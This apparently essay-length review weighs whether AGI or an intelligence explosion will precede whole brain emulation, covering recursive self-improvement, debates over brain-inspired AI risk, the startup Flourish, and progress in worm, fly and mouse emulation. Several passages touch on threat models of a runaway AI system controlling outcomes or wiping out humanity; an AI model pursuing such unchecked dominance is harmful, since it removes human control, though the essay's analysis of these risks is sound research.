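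Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed what lets one competitor pull far ahead of the others. Hanson noted that the first successful form of life seems to have left no trace of any rival, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaks, since people can copy what their neighbours do. Yudkowsky accepted that leaks mattered, but expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists.

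Yudkowsky's argument about Engelbart is the stronger one. An AI that designs a better AI produces a more intelligent programmer, whereas a mouse only makes a programmer slightly faster. Hanson's point about small insights still applies to how companies build AI now, because they depend on chips, data centres and published research from thousands of other people. Even an AI that improves its own software would need a great deal from outside.

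This dispute matters for uploading even if AI comes first on both accounts. If one system pulls far ahead, whoever controls it, or the system itself, may decide whether anyone is uploaded. If progress is spread across many companies, brain research could speed up along with other fields, and several groups might achieve uploading while AI was still improving.

### What would count as AI improving itself

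AI can help with AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) counts self-improvement as recursive only if the program also gets better at improving itself. A program that only tunes its own settings or gets more memory doesn't qualify, but one that invented a faster type of memory could.

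He uses a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form computers can run, to illustrate how such a process can stall. If it optimised its own code, it might become 20% faster. When the faster version repeated the process, it might gain only another 3%, and after a few more rounds it would gain nothing. The gains would run out because the compiler would be faster but no better at finding improvements.

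In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software capable of full recursive self-improvement. He called it an open question whether any system could deliberately invent one more capable than itself. He also described a mixed case, in which human scientists use better and better software to design AI. He classed this as indirect improvement because the scientists stay the same. Companies now use language models to write code and help with experiments for later models, so software does a much larger share of the work of AI development than it did when he wrote.

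But the share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. Suppose that AI took over a quarter of a laboratory's work and did it instantly. The other three-quarters would take as long as before, so the laboratory would work only a third faster:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33

On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. In practice it would have to do more than half, because its work also takes time and people have to check it. AI could make up for some of this by doing research that the laboratory would never have attempted, which a count of existing tasks would not include.

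The share depends on what counts as leading the work. If a person chose the question and judged the result, an AI that wrote most of the code for the experiment might be leading under one definition and assisting under another. Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's research to check, so such figures usually come from the company developing the AI. The company's impression of its own speed is also hard for outsiders to check.

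Even a reliable measurement showing that AI had doubled the speed of research would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. A laboratory that permanently doubles its speed will produce its next ten years of results in five. An explosion requires the AI developed in those five years to raise the pace again, and its successors to keep raising it. The useful evidence is therefore a series of measurements over several generations of AI, preferably made by people outside the company.

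Uploading needs much less than superintelligent AI. A single large, lasting improvement in research tools could shorten the work on brain scanning by decades.

### AGI first, or a completed explosion first

People often confuse the forecast that AGI will arrive before uploading with the much stronger forecast that an intelligence explosion will finish before uploading arrives. The second forecast also requires the explosion to happen, and to finish before AI-assisted neuroscientists can upload anyone.

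Suppose, for illustration, that uploading arrives 20 years after AGI and that each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last. If a generation takes a year, AI will be less than seven times as capable as the first AGI when the first person is uploaded, and will need another 29 generations to become 100 times as capable. Uploading would then arrive in the middle of the explosion. If a generation takes a month, AI will become 100 times as capable in about four years, long before uploading. If returns diminish and the improvements level off early, AGI could still come before uploading, but without an explosion.

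In 1999, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* equated AI with "the full Singularity", because he expected a seed AI to pass human level and continue far beyond it. Chalmers allowed decades between human-level AI and AI+, and decades more before superintelligence, so even someone who accepts his whole argument could expect people to be uploaded in between.

AGI is now more likely to arrive before uploading than after it, because developers have a method that keeps producing more capable systems, while neuroscientists still can't work out how a human brain's neurons behave from a scan of its structure. The evidence is weaker that an intelligence explosion would also finish before uploading. That would require the returns to self-improvement to hold up over many generations of AI systems, and each generation to stay short. No one has observed either over enough generations to know whether these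 conditions will hold.

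## The view that brain research produces brain-inspired AI before a full emulation

An unfinished emulation can't be used to upload anyone, but AI developers could use a single mechanism from it. If such mechanisms improve AI enough, brain research will lead to brain-inspired AI first, and uploading will come later or not at all.

Supporters of emulation also expect some of this borrowing and see it as a benefit. The Asimov Press essay describes brain models as a way to find nature's solutions to computing problems and use them elsewhere, much as people have borrowed drugs and materials from nature.

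### Bostrom's worry about arriving halfway

Bostrom gave the best-known warning about this in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three routes. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, so its makers would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation should inherit from the person it copies, because engineers can borrow the brain's way of learning without whatever makes people care about one another.

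Bostrom also doubted that reaching emulation first would remove the danger from AI. AI built from scratch is easier to improve and would probably overtake emulations eventually, so people would go through two risky transitions instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI built from scratch has a 20% chance of disaster and moving to emulations has a 5% chance. Emulation first is then safer only if the later move to AI has less than about a 16% chance of disaster, since 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.80.

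Eth, then in Yale's applied physics department, thought the later risk would be low enough because people could choose whom to upload based on ability and ethics. He expected the emulations' speed to help them make AI safe and to give the AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from. But he conceded that in an economy like the one in *The Age of Em*, employers would select emulations for profit, and competition might push firms to skimp on safety.

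The forum discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* gives a different reason that a period of emulations might be short. An employer who could edit an emulation would remove the parts that didn't help with the job, connect it directly to other software and change what it found rewarding. After enough editing, the worker would be brain-inspired AI. If such editing is easy, Hanson's economy of copied people might never develop, but this is much less likely if small changes tend to break a mind.

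Eth combined these considerations in a curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first as designs become more brain-like and messier, then rises steeply once the AI is close enough to a human to have human values. The curve is based on his judgement rather than measurements, but it shows why someone could think emulation is the safest outcome and still oppose working towards it. Bostrom reached roughly that conclusion, suggesting that it might be better to promote AI built from scratch to avoid ending up with brain-inspired AI.

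### Eth's argument for neural probes

Eth looked for a technology that would help emulation more than it helped brain-inspired AI. He chose nanoscale neural probes, which don't yet exist but would monitor every neuron in a large living circuit, including many of its chemical signals. Electron microscopes show structure but only in dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes that record from single cells can't cover a large circuit.

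Eth thought emulation would need the probes because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input, do some computing of their own. About 200 less common chemicals modify signalling alongside some 10 common neurotransmitters, and neurons can influence one another through local electric fields. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed combining scans of dead brains with experiments on isolated tissue, but Eth doubted that isolated cells would behave as they do in a living brain. Designers of brain-inspired AI could do without such detail by writing their own algorithms for whatever they didn't understand.

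But the probes would also help brain-inspired AI arrive before AI built from scratch. Eth answered that emulation and brain-inspired AI would probably arrive close together, so a small push could reverse their order, while the gap between either of them and AI built from scratch was likely to be larger.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that emulation would arrive between 0 and 10 years after brain-inspired AI, and that AI built from scratch could arrive anywhere from 40 years before brain-inspired AI to 40 years after it, with every gap equally likely. Brain-inspired AI then comes first half the time. Now let the probes bring emulation two years closer to brain-inspired AI, and move brain-inspired AI two years ahead relative to AI built from scratch. The chance that brain-inspired AI comes first is now

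(42 / 80) × (8 / 10) = 42%

But if the probes help both kinds of brain research equally, the second factor disappears and the chance rises to 52.5%. So the argument depends on the probes helping emulation more. Eth shows only that brain-inspired AI needs them less, and its developers might still find them extremely useful. And if AI built from scratch arrives well before either, as now seems probable, the probes would hardly change the order.

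The discussion under Daniel Eth's forum post about the paper also weakened the claim that emulation needs nanotechnology. One commenter pointed out that biologists already study very small structures with other tools. Eth replied that anything with working parts between 1 and 100 nanometres counts as nanotechnology, including much of biotechnology. He is probably right under that definition, but it makes the claim too broad to help a funder decide what to build.

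Another commenter suggested uploading people gradually, through a prosthesis that runs a general version of the cortex's algorithm and slowly takes over from the ageing brain. Eth replied that without very detailed knowledge of the brain, the result might be intelligent but act quite unlike the person, in which case it would be better to call it brain-inspired AI.

### The case against emulation research

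*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) argues that people shouldn't try to emulate brains for this reason. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong after news of the AI company Flourish's funding in June 2026. The author is almost certainly Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, because a commenter mentions that the author co-wrote the paper on logical induction, and the piece cites notes by "tsvibt".

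Benson-Tilsen believes that superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity. He thinks a true human emulation could help prevent this, but he objects to the research needed to make one. A working emulation must reproduce many mechanisms, from electrical signals that last milliseconds to changes in gene activity and cell shape that take hours or days. Cell types vary in how common they are, and brain areas in how easy they are to reach, so researchers will solve some of these problems years before others.

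By that stage researchers will have partial brain emulations, or at least the tools to make them. A partial emulation needn't speak or think, and Benson-Tilsen would count a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as one. He expects AI developers to take whatever is useful, because their job is to find uses for pieces of intelligence and they already have the computers and staff. This could happen even if a team doesn't publish its models, because a method for copying a whole brain will also copy a piece of cortex, and people take such knowledge with them when they change jobs.

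Because there are so few recordings from human neurons, a team will be tempted to fill in the missing mechanisms with machine learning. Benson-Tilsen argues that training a system to work well is much easier than finding the rule a human neuron follows. The resulting program might match a person for 30 seconds and then drift, because its artificial learning rules would change it in ways a human brain wouldn't change. It would be more capable than the partial emulation the team started with but less human, and other developers could repeat the process.

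He concludes that solving nearly all of emulation would be very good, but that solving 5% to 95% of it would be quite bad, and that most projects would stop somewhere in that range. The percentages express his opinion and are not estimates from data.

Benson-Tilsen considers several ways to keep emulation research from advancing brain-inspired AI. A team could leave out plasticity, but he thinks an emulation that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model. The team could work in secret, but he doubts that such a large, long project could prevent leaks. Or it could copy the brain without trying to understand it, as Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests. He thinks that in practice the team would still have to test its methods on small pieces of brain and build models of neurons, both of which he wants to keep from AI developers.

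Some commenters were less worried about copying. One noted that researchers can inspect every value inside today's AI systems and still have no theory of intelligence, so a copied brain might be just as hard to learn from. That is a fair point about finding a theory, but developers can use a component they don't understand. Benson-Tilsen gave the example of a mouse emulation, which someone else could enlarge and train further.

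Another objection was that AI companies are improving their systems quickly enough without brain research. He replied that people want emulations as a safeguard because they expect them to have some important ability that AI lacks. If they are right, the project will have put that ability into a computer before the emulation is finished, and someone could take it. Otherwise, the emulation won't be much of a safeguard. This reply works against people who want emulation to make AI safer, but it has less force against someone who simply wants to be uploaded.

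Partial results will almost certainly come before a whole emulation, since nearly all research proceeds that way. It is much less certain that they will be useful to AI developers, who already have learning methods that work. A slightly better model of a neuron may add nothing to those methods. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that he is not an expert in neuroscience and that he formed most of these opinions recently. Anyone who doubts that superhuman AI would be catastrophic can accept the forecast and welcome the result.

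### Byrnes's defence of connectomics

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that a project to fully emulate a human brain would probably produce dangerous capabilities along the way. But he argued for mapping brains in a 2023 post, *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, and defended that position in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's essay.

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this is the part AI developers would want. They can already study it through tens of thousands of papers and a detailed map of a piece of mouse cortex, so he expects them to learn little more from a map of the whole brain. A connectome also records the brain at only one moment, so while it might help someone work out what an animal knows, it doesn't show how the animal learns.

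Byrnes hopes to learn more about a different part of the brain, which he calls the "Steering Subsystem". It contains the circuits for innate drives, including those behind compassion and loneliness, and he describes it as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Neuroscientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate the whole set would take centuries. A connectome could help them choose which groups to study. Byrnes thinks the findings would help with alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse, but would barely help make AI more capable.

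Benson-Tilsen replied that a published connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build, and he was sceptical that it would help much with alignment. But he conceded that he didn't know whether mapping alone would make AI more capable, and that his argument was mainly about projects that aim for a full emulation.

The two also want different things from research. Benson-Tilsen mostly wants to delay AGI, so he considers even a small acceleration a serious downside. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can delay it indefinitely, and he will accept a small acceleration for a better chance of solving alignment. More data about connectomes wouldn't resolve that part of the disagreement.

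### An estimate of about one day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, puts a number on the acceleration. It estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Spending $100 million on emulation would therefore bring AI forward by

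365 × 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8 days

The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The time left until AGI doesn't affect them, because a longer wait makes the $100 million a smaller share of all neuroscience but also leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to.

The 3% comes partly from the history of AI. The memo lists 20 important advances and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. It finds a weak connection in five and none in the other 13, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ideas have also travelled from AI to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, a method that learns from changes in predicted reward, dates from 1988, and neuroscientists found a similar signal in dopamine neurons in 1997.

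The memo also notes that AI companies and laboratories spend at least 25 times as much on research as the world spends on neuroscience relevant to computation. They would presumably fund more brain research if it were good value. This comparison is weaker evidence than the history, since companies often neglect research that is slow to make money and that competitors can copy.

The author produced these figures with help from the language model Claude and calls them rough. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats emulation funding as ordinary neuroscience funding. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI has taken few ideas from brains so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. He worries about a project that nearly succeeds, and past averages are little help in judging that risk. An average acceleration of 0.8 days could mean a tiny gain every time, or a 1 in 2,300 chance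 of gaining five years. The memo does allow for a breakthrough, with a 20% chance per decade and a five-year effect. That would raise neuroscience's share of AI progress to 10% and the estimated acceleration to between two and three days.

Both could be right, because the next $100 million for emulation may have almost no effect on AI even though a programme that came close to a human emulation could have a very large one.

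### Flourish

Flourish is deliberately trying to extract the useful parts of the brain's design. *SiliconANGLE's AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) puts its funding at $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, and its value at $2.5 billion. This article and the other accounts below all rely on Wired's reporting, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists, the source of the phrase "core algorithm", as wanting to collect brain data at several scales to discover that algorithm.

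According to *bb.lv's Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), Flourish promised investors a system called Cortex AI that would keep learning after its release, and co-founder Thomas Reardon wants it to run on 50 watts or less. The company acknowledged in June 2026 that it had no results to show yet, though it hoped to present several models soon.

*РБК-Україна's ChatGPT може стати застарілим* adds that Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that it regards as the cortex's basic computing units. It is also designing a memory system based on the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps form new memories. The company expects a full counterpart to the human brain to take seven to ten years, but plans to sell products much sooner. Flourish isn't trying to upload anyone, but its schedule follows the order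 Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen expect, with useful parts first and a whole brain later.

РБК-Україна also repeats a claim that a fruit fly's neural network proved ten times as efficient as a transformer, without specifying the task or the measure. SiliconANGLE reports the company's comparison that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain, but this is little evidence of their relative efficiency unless the two are doing the same work.

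Other funders are interested in the same questions. *Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on a programme led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao to study how the brain produces experience and intelligent behaviour. The LessWrong memo puts spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions a year. Any brain-derived breakthrough could easily come from one of these larger programmes. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if one of them discovered the dangerous algorithms first, an emulation project would have far fewer dangerous ideas left to leak and might be worth attempting.

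### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence for this view would be a mechanism that researchers found in a brain and that then measurably improved a leading AI system. The discovery in the brain would have to come first, because people can nearly always find some likeness to the brain in a method that engineers invented without looking at it. Developers would have to train the system with and without the mechanism, using the same data and computing power, and other groups would have to get the same result. The gain would also have to hold in very large models, since many changes that help small models stop helping as the models grow.

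Flourish has set goals that outsiders could check. If Cortex AI matched a good language model while running on 50 watts, and kept learning without losing its older skills, that would be strong evidence for brain-inspired AI. The result would support Benson-Tilsen's case against emulation only if the crucial mechanism came from work that emulation also needs, such as detailed models of plasticity.

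If researchers built a mouse emulation that learned as a living mouse does, and AI developers found nothing in it worth using, that would be strong evidence against this view. No one has built such an emulation yet, and AGI may well arrive before anyone runs this test.

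## How far brain emulation has got

No one has yet faithfully emulated any animal, not even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 300 neurons. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the evidence for *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. No one has recorded that large a share of an animal's neurons at once while telling single neurons apart. However, recordings now collect about a hundred times as much data per second as they did when the 2008 roadmap appeared.

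Most of the figures in this table come from their report:

| | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Neurons recorded at once | Behaviour reproduced by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | The whole nervous system, with about ten datasets from different worms | About half | Crawling in a zigzag towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but people are still correcting the tracing | 70–80%, about once a second | Holding position in moving water |
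| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain, and in one male the nerve cord too | Much of the brain, mostly without separating single neurons | Neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex (0.2% of the brain), mostly uncorrected | Up to 1 million near the surface, twice a second | None, though models match some activity in the visual cortex |
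| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex (less than a millionth of the brain), mostly uncorrected | About 100 per probe | None, though a simulated cerebellum matched some activity in an eye reflex |

A good model needs both a wiring map and recordings of neural activity, preferably from the same animal. The best recordings come from zebrafish larvae, which are transparent, but the best wiring maps come from fruit flies, whose brains contain many air-filled tubes that scatter light and make recording difficult.

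A team from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus has come closest to this. It recorded about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours, though about a hundred times too slowly to follow the fastest neurons, and then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. According to Asimov Press, the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

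The zebrafish model in the table is based on recordings of how different types of neuron respond to moving scenes, not on a connectome. Its developers represented each type as a single unit and put the resulting model in a robot, which could hold its place in a stream by sight. The model simulates one behaviour well, but it wasn't designed to reproduce the fish's circuits neuron by neuron.

### Why the worm still has no emulation

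In 1986, White and colleagues published the wiring of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm C. elegans, after 15 years of tracing them by hand on printed micrographs. Sceptics often argue that if nobody can emulate this worm forty years later, human emulation seems very distant.

The usual answer is that the map was only a small part of what people needed to emulate the worm. The 1986 map combined several worms, and later studies found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The map also contained little information about how each neuron responds. To measure that directly, a researcher has to cut open an immobilised worm and attach electrodes to one or a few cells at a time. Most of the worm's neurons therefore have no measured values to put into a model. Many of them also change their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so the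 simple spiking models that people use for other animals don't suit them.

Recording neural activity throughout a moving worm is also hard. Its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second and its body bends into loops, so tracking software loses the neurons. One of the better datasets covers about 150 neurons in each worm's head for 16 minutes.

Some signals also bypass the wiring. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the connectome didn't predict, partly because neurons release chemicals called neuropeptides, which can reach other cells without a synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included any.

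Another project shows how large the shortage of data is. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, and could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. They estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A model that used the wiring might need fewer, but nobody knows how many it would need.

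BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further than earlier worm models because its neurons and body affect each other. The neurons drive 96 muscles that move the body through a simulated fluid, and the movement changes what the sensory neurons detect. In OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, the simulated neurons moved the body but received nothing back from it. BAAIWorm's virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does. When the team removed the synapses from the model, the worm could no longer crawl forward properly.

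The neurons in BAAIWorm are detailed, with compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. But the team checked only five neurons against electrode recordings and set the others' values according to their function. It then adjusted the synapses until the model's pattern of activity resembled recordings from real worms. It did not strictly require each synapse to act as its known transmitter would, so the model may reproduce the worm's activity through mechanisms that real worms don't use.

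BAAIWorm includes only 136 of the worm's neurons. It does not sleep, search for food or learn to avoid harmful smells, as real worms do.

The difficulty of emulating the worm is weaker evidence against emulation than it first seems, because nobody has ever funded a single project to collect all the missing data. Different laboratories hold different parts of the data in different formats. But if well-funded projects on flies and fish run into the same difficulty, the lack of such a project will soon stop being a plausible explanation.

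### The 2024 model of a fly's brain

The fruit fly is the best example of what can be modelled from a connectome alone. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* a model of about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They built it from FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain that had taken 33 person-years to correct.

The model gives every neuron the same simple rule, the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with the same threshold and time constants. The neurons differ only in their connections. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

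w_ij = W · s_j · n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single constant for the whole brain. If a neuron has 20 synapses onto one cell and 5 onto another, each of its spikes affects the first cell four times as strongly.

Electron microscope images don't directly show whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, so Shiu's team used machine-learning predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. The team treated acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. It also counted dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as excitatory, which is crude because these chemicals often change how a circuit behaves over longer periods.

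That left only W to fit. The team made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and adjusted W until motor neuron 9, which helps extend the fly's feeding tube, reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate. They could then activate other sensory neurons and see where the activity spread.

The researchers tested the model in three ways. They compared its activity with recordings from living flies. They silenced neurons in the model and checked whether silencing the same neurons in real flies had the predicted effect. They also used light to switch on particular neurons in real flies and checked whether this triggered feeding or grooming as predicted. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was right in 91% of 164 predictions.

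News reports often give a different figure. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* says the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, and so does the company announcement in Human Progress' *The First Multi Behavior Brain Upload*. "Motor behaviour" is a strange description, because the 2024 model had no body. It could only predict which neurons would fire and, from that, what a real fly would do. The 91% figure is more informative because the report that gives it also states the number of tests and has Shiu as a co-author.

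Neither number means the model reproduces over 90% of what a fly does. The tests mostly covered feeding and grooming, and the team had already used the feeding circuit to set W. The percentage also depends on which predictions the team chose to test, since some are much easier to get right than others.

The rest of the model's brain is silent until someone stimulates its neurons, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. This makes inhibition hard to study, because inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model also leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and has no way to represent hunger, so its response to sugar would be the same for a starving fly as for a full one.

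Even so, getting so many predictions right with one fitted number is impressive. A separate model of the fly's visual system also supports the idea that wiring matters. Lappalainen and colleagues trained it to detect motion, and its success depended heavily on having the correct connections and signs.

Inferring function from wiring may work better in flies than in mammals. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that brains are very similar from one fly to another and their wiring largely determines function, while learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. A fly's sense of direction, for example, relies on a ring of neurons, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Someone looking at the wiring has a fair chance of guessing what such a circuit does.

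### Giving the fly model a body

Shiu is also a senior scientist at Eon Systems, which connected his model to a simulated body in March 2026. The body came from NeuroMechFly, a Lausanne project, and runs in a physics simulator. In the company's video, the fly walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, called the system the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours.

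The 2024 model stopped at the motor neurons, but the link in the new version lets the fly's movements change what it senses next.

The FlyWire map covers only the brain and leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which contains much of the circuitry for moving the legs. A model built on that map might signal when to walk, but something else has to coordinate the legs. In Eon's fly, the pre-trained controllers did that, so the realistic walking in the video is poor evidence that the brain model is realistic.

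A better test would be to shuffle the brain's connections and run the virtual fly again. If it still walked and groomed convincingly, the original wiring couldn't have contributed much to that behavior. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, outsiders could download the brain model at the time of the announcement, but Eon hadn't released the code that connected it to the body. That made the most interesting part of the claim hard to check.

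Eon Systems called the fly "very much a work-in-progress", but The Decoder reports that the company wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by early 2028.

### The male fly map and the game demonstrations

A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system became widely known in September 2026, though Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed it as complete and public in 2025. Janelia produced the map with help from Google. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a single fly, with about 166,000 neurons.

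Within days, programmers were connecting it to games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* mentions Doom and Super Mario 64, and Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) adds Minecraft, parallel parking and Bitcoin trading. Some people concluded that programmers had uploaded a fly and were making it play.

Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked at the code where he could find it. He concluded that most of these projects don't show a complete path from the fly's senses through its brain to its movements. One demonstration used Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its author said the system had overlearned one song and couldn't play others. The system barely used its visual input. Mineault thinks getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

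In several other projects, a conventional neural network learned to play by reading the activity of the simulated fly neurons. Such a network can often find something useful in any sufficiently varied set of signals, so a high score reveals little about the fly. Other programmers let training change the connections inside the model. The resulting model may keep the fly's pattern of which neurons connect to which, but training on the game sets the strengths of those connections.

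The fly's wiring map could not have supplied the right synapse strengths. Mineault points out that it counts synapses but doesn't measure the current each one passes or the delay. Shiu's model uses one constant and shared default values instead. That was good enough for simple feeding responses, but there is no reason to expect it to capture a particular fly's habits.

An upload of a particular fly would need to have that fly's habits. Genetically identical flies can differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and these preferences can last for days. A team could therefore measure a fly's preference, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation turns the same way. None of the game demonstrations included a test like this.

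### What is missing in mice and humans

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and most of them are too deep to record with light. Microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. To follow all 70 million neurons at 200 measurements a second, researchers would need

70,000,000 × 200 = 14 billion measurements per second

The largest recordings cover about 1 million neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements per second. That is 7,000 times too few, and no foreseeable method would provide enough.

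Recording neural activity is much harder in humans, because the optical methods require genetic changes to neurons. In one study of surgical patients, a single electrode probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then using those rules to fill in what can't be recorded in larger animals. This approach is sensible, but nobody has shown that the rules will transfer from a fish to a mouse, let alone to a human.

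Recordings alone may not reveal the rules even in small animals, since very different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by switching neurons on and off and recording the effects. A fly has too many pairs of neurons to test them all, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues propose testing those first, which would reduce the number of interactions to test from about 20 billion to 2 million. This could miss some interactions, because signals in the worm experiments often travelled between neurons that had no direct connection.

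Researchers modelling mammalian brains have had to guess at connections that haven't been mapped. The Allen Institute built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, using average connection patterns because no full map was available. The model matched many recorded firing rates, but researchers later found that its electrical currents didn't match those in real mice. They improved the fit by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas.

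The largest human model required even more guesswork. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. They estimated the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain, made with MRI, which can't show individual cells. They gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the true number. The project showed that computers could run a network of that size, but it didn't emulate the researcher's brain.

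Almost all brain emulations lack plasticity. To find the rules for it, researchers need to see the same kinds of synapse before and after an animal learns. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset of this kind for zebrafish. In mice, experience changes the wiring, so studying learning would mean mapping several brains, and nobody has yet funded the mapping of even one.

### The cost of mapping a mouse

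In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Asimov Press, the Trust put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading, which means correcting the software's tracing errors, at $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Even the proofreading figure may have been too low. According to the same essay, proofreading a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000, which would come to $70 billion for the whole brain.

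New software has changed this estimate the most. Google's PATHFINDER was trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize realistic shapes, and it rejects connections that would produce an implausible one. Asimov Press says it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would lower Wellcome's cost range to roughly $90–260 million.

Expansion microscopy could also help, because it can use cheaper light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. One team expanded mouse cortex about 16 times and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, 67 microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in five years, if they ran without stopping and the method worked equally well throughout the brain.

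E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, tries to prevent tracing errors instead of correcting them. It uses viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, then stains the proteins so that neighbouring cells have different colours. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour, but the piece was only about 1/45,000 of a mouse brain. The method also can't help with an already preserved human brain, because living cells have to make the proteins.

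An Asimov Press essay first puts the cost of a mouse connectome at $100 million and later at the "low hundreds of millions". The higher figure is more plausible. The essay gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would take about 6.7 million of them, and $100 million would pay less than $15 an hour, even if none of it were spent on microscopes.

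### Schons's dates and budgets

The essay's author is Max Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report. He gives some of the few recent forecasts that cover the whole process, including recording and modelling as well as mapping:

| Species | Expected date | Budget | What the emulation would represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 3–8 years from 2026 | About $100 million | A typical member of the species |
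| Mouse | The 2030s, or up to ten years later | About $1 billion, or up to ten times more | A typical mouse |
| Human | The late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, or up to ten times more | A human brain, but no particular person's |

The mouse and human dates assume that the small-animal project succeeds first. Schons describes his numbers as guesses based on trends and conversations with experts. With his margins, the human date could be anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, a range too wide to be much help in predicting whether emulation will come before AGI.

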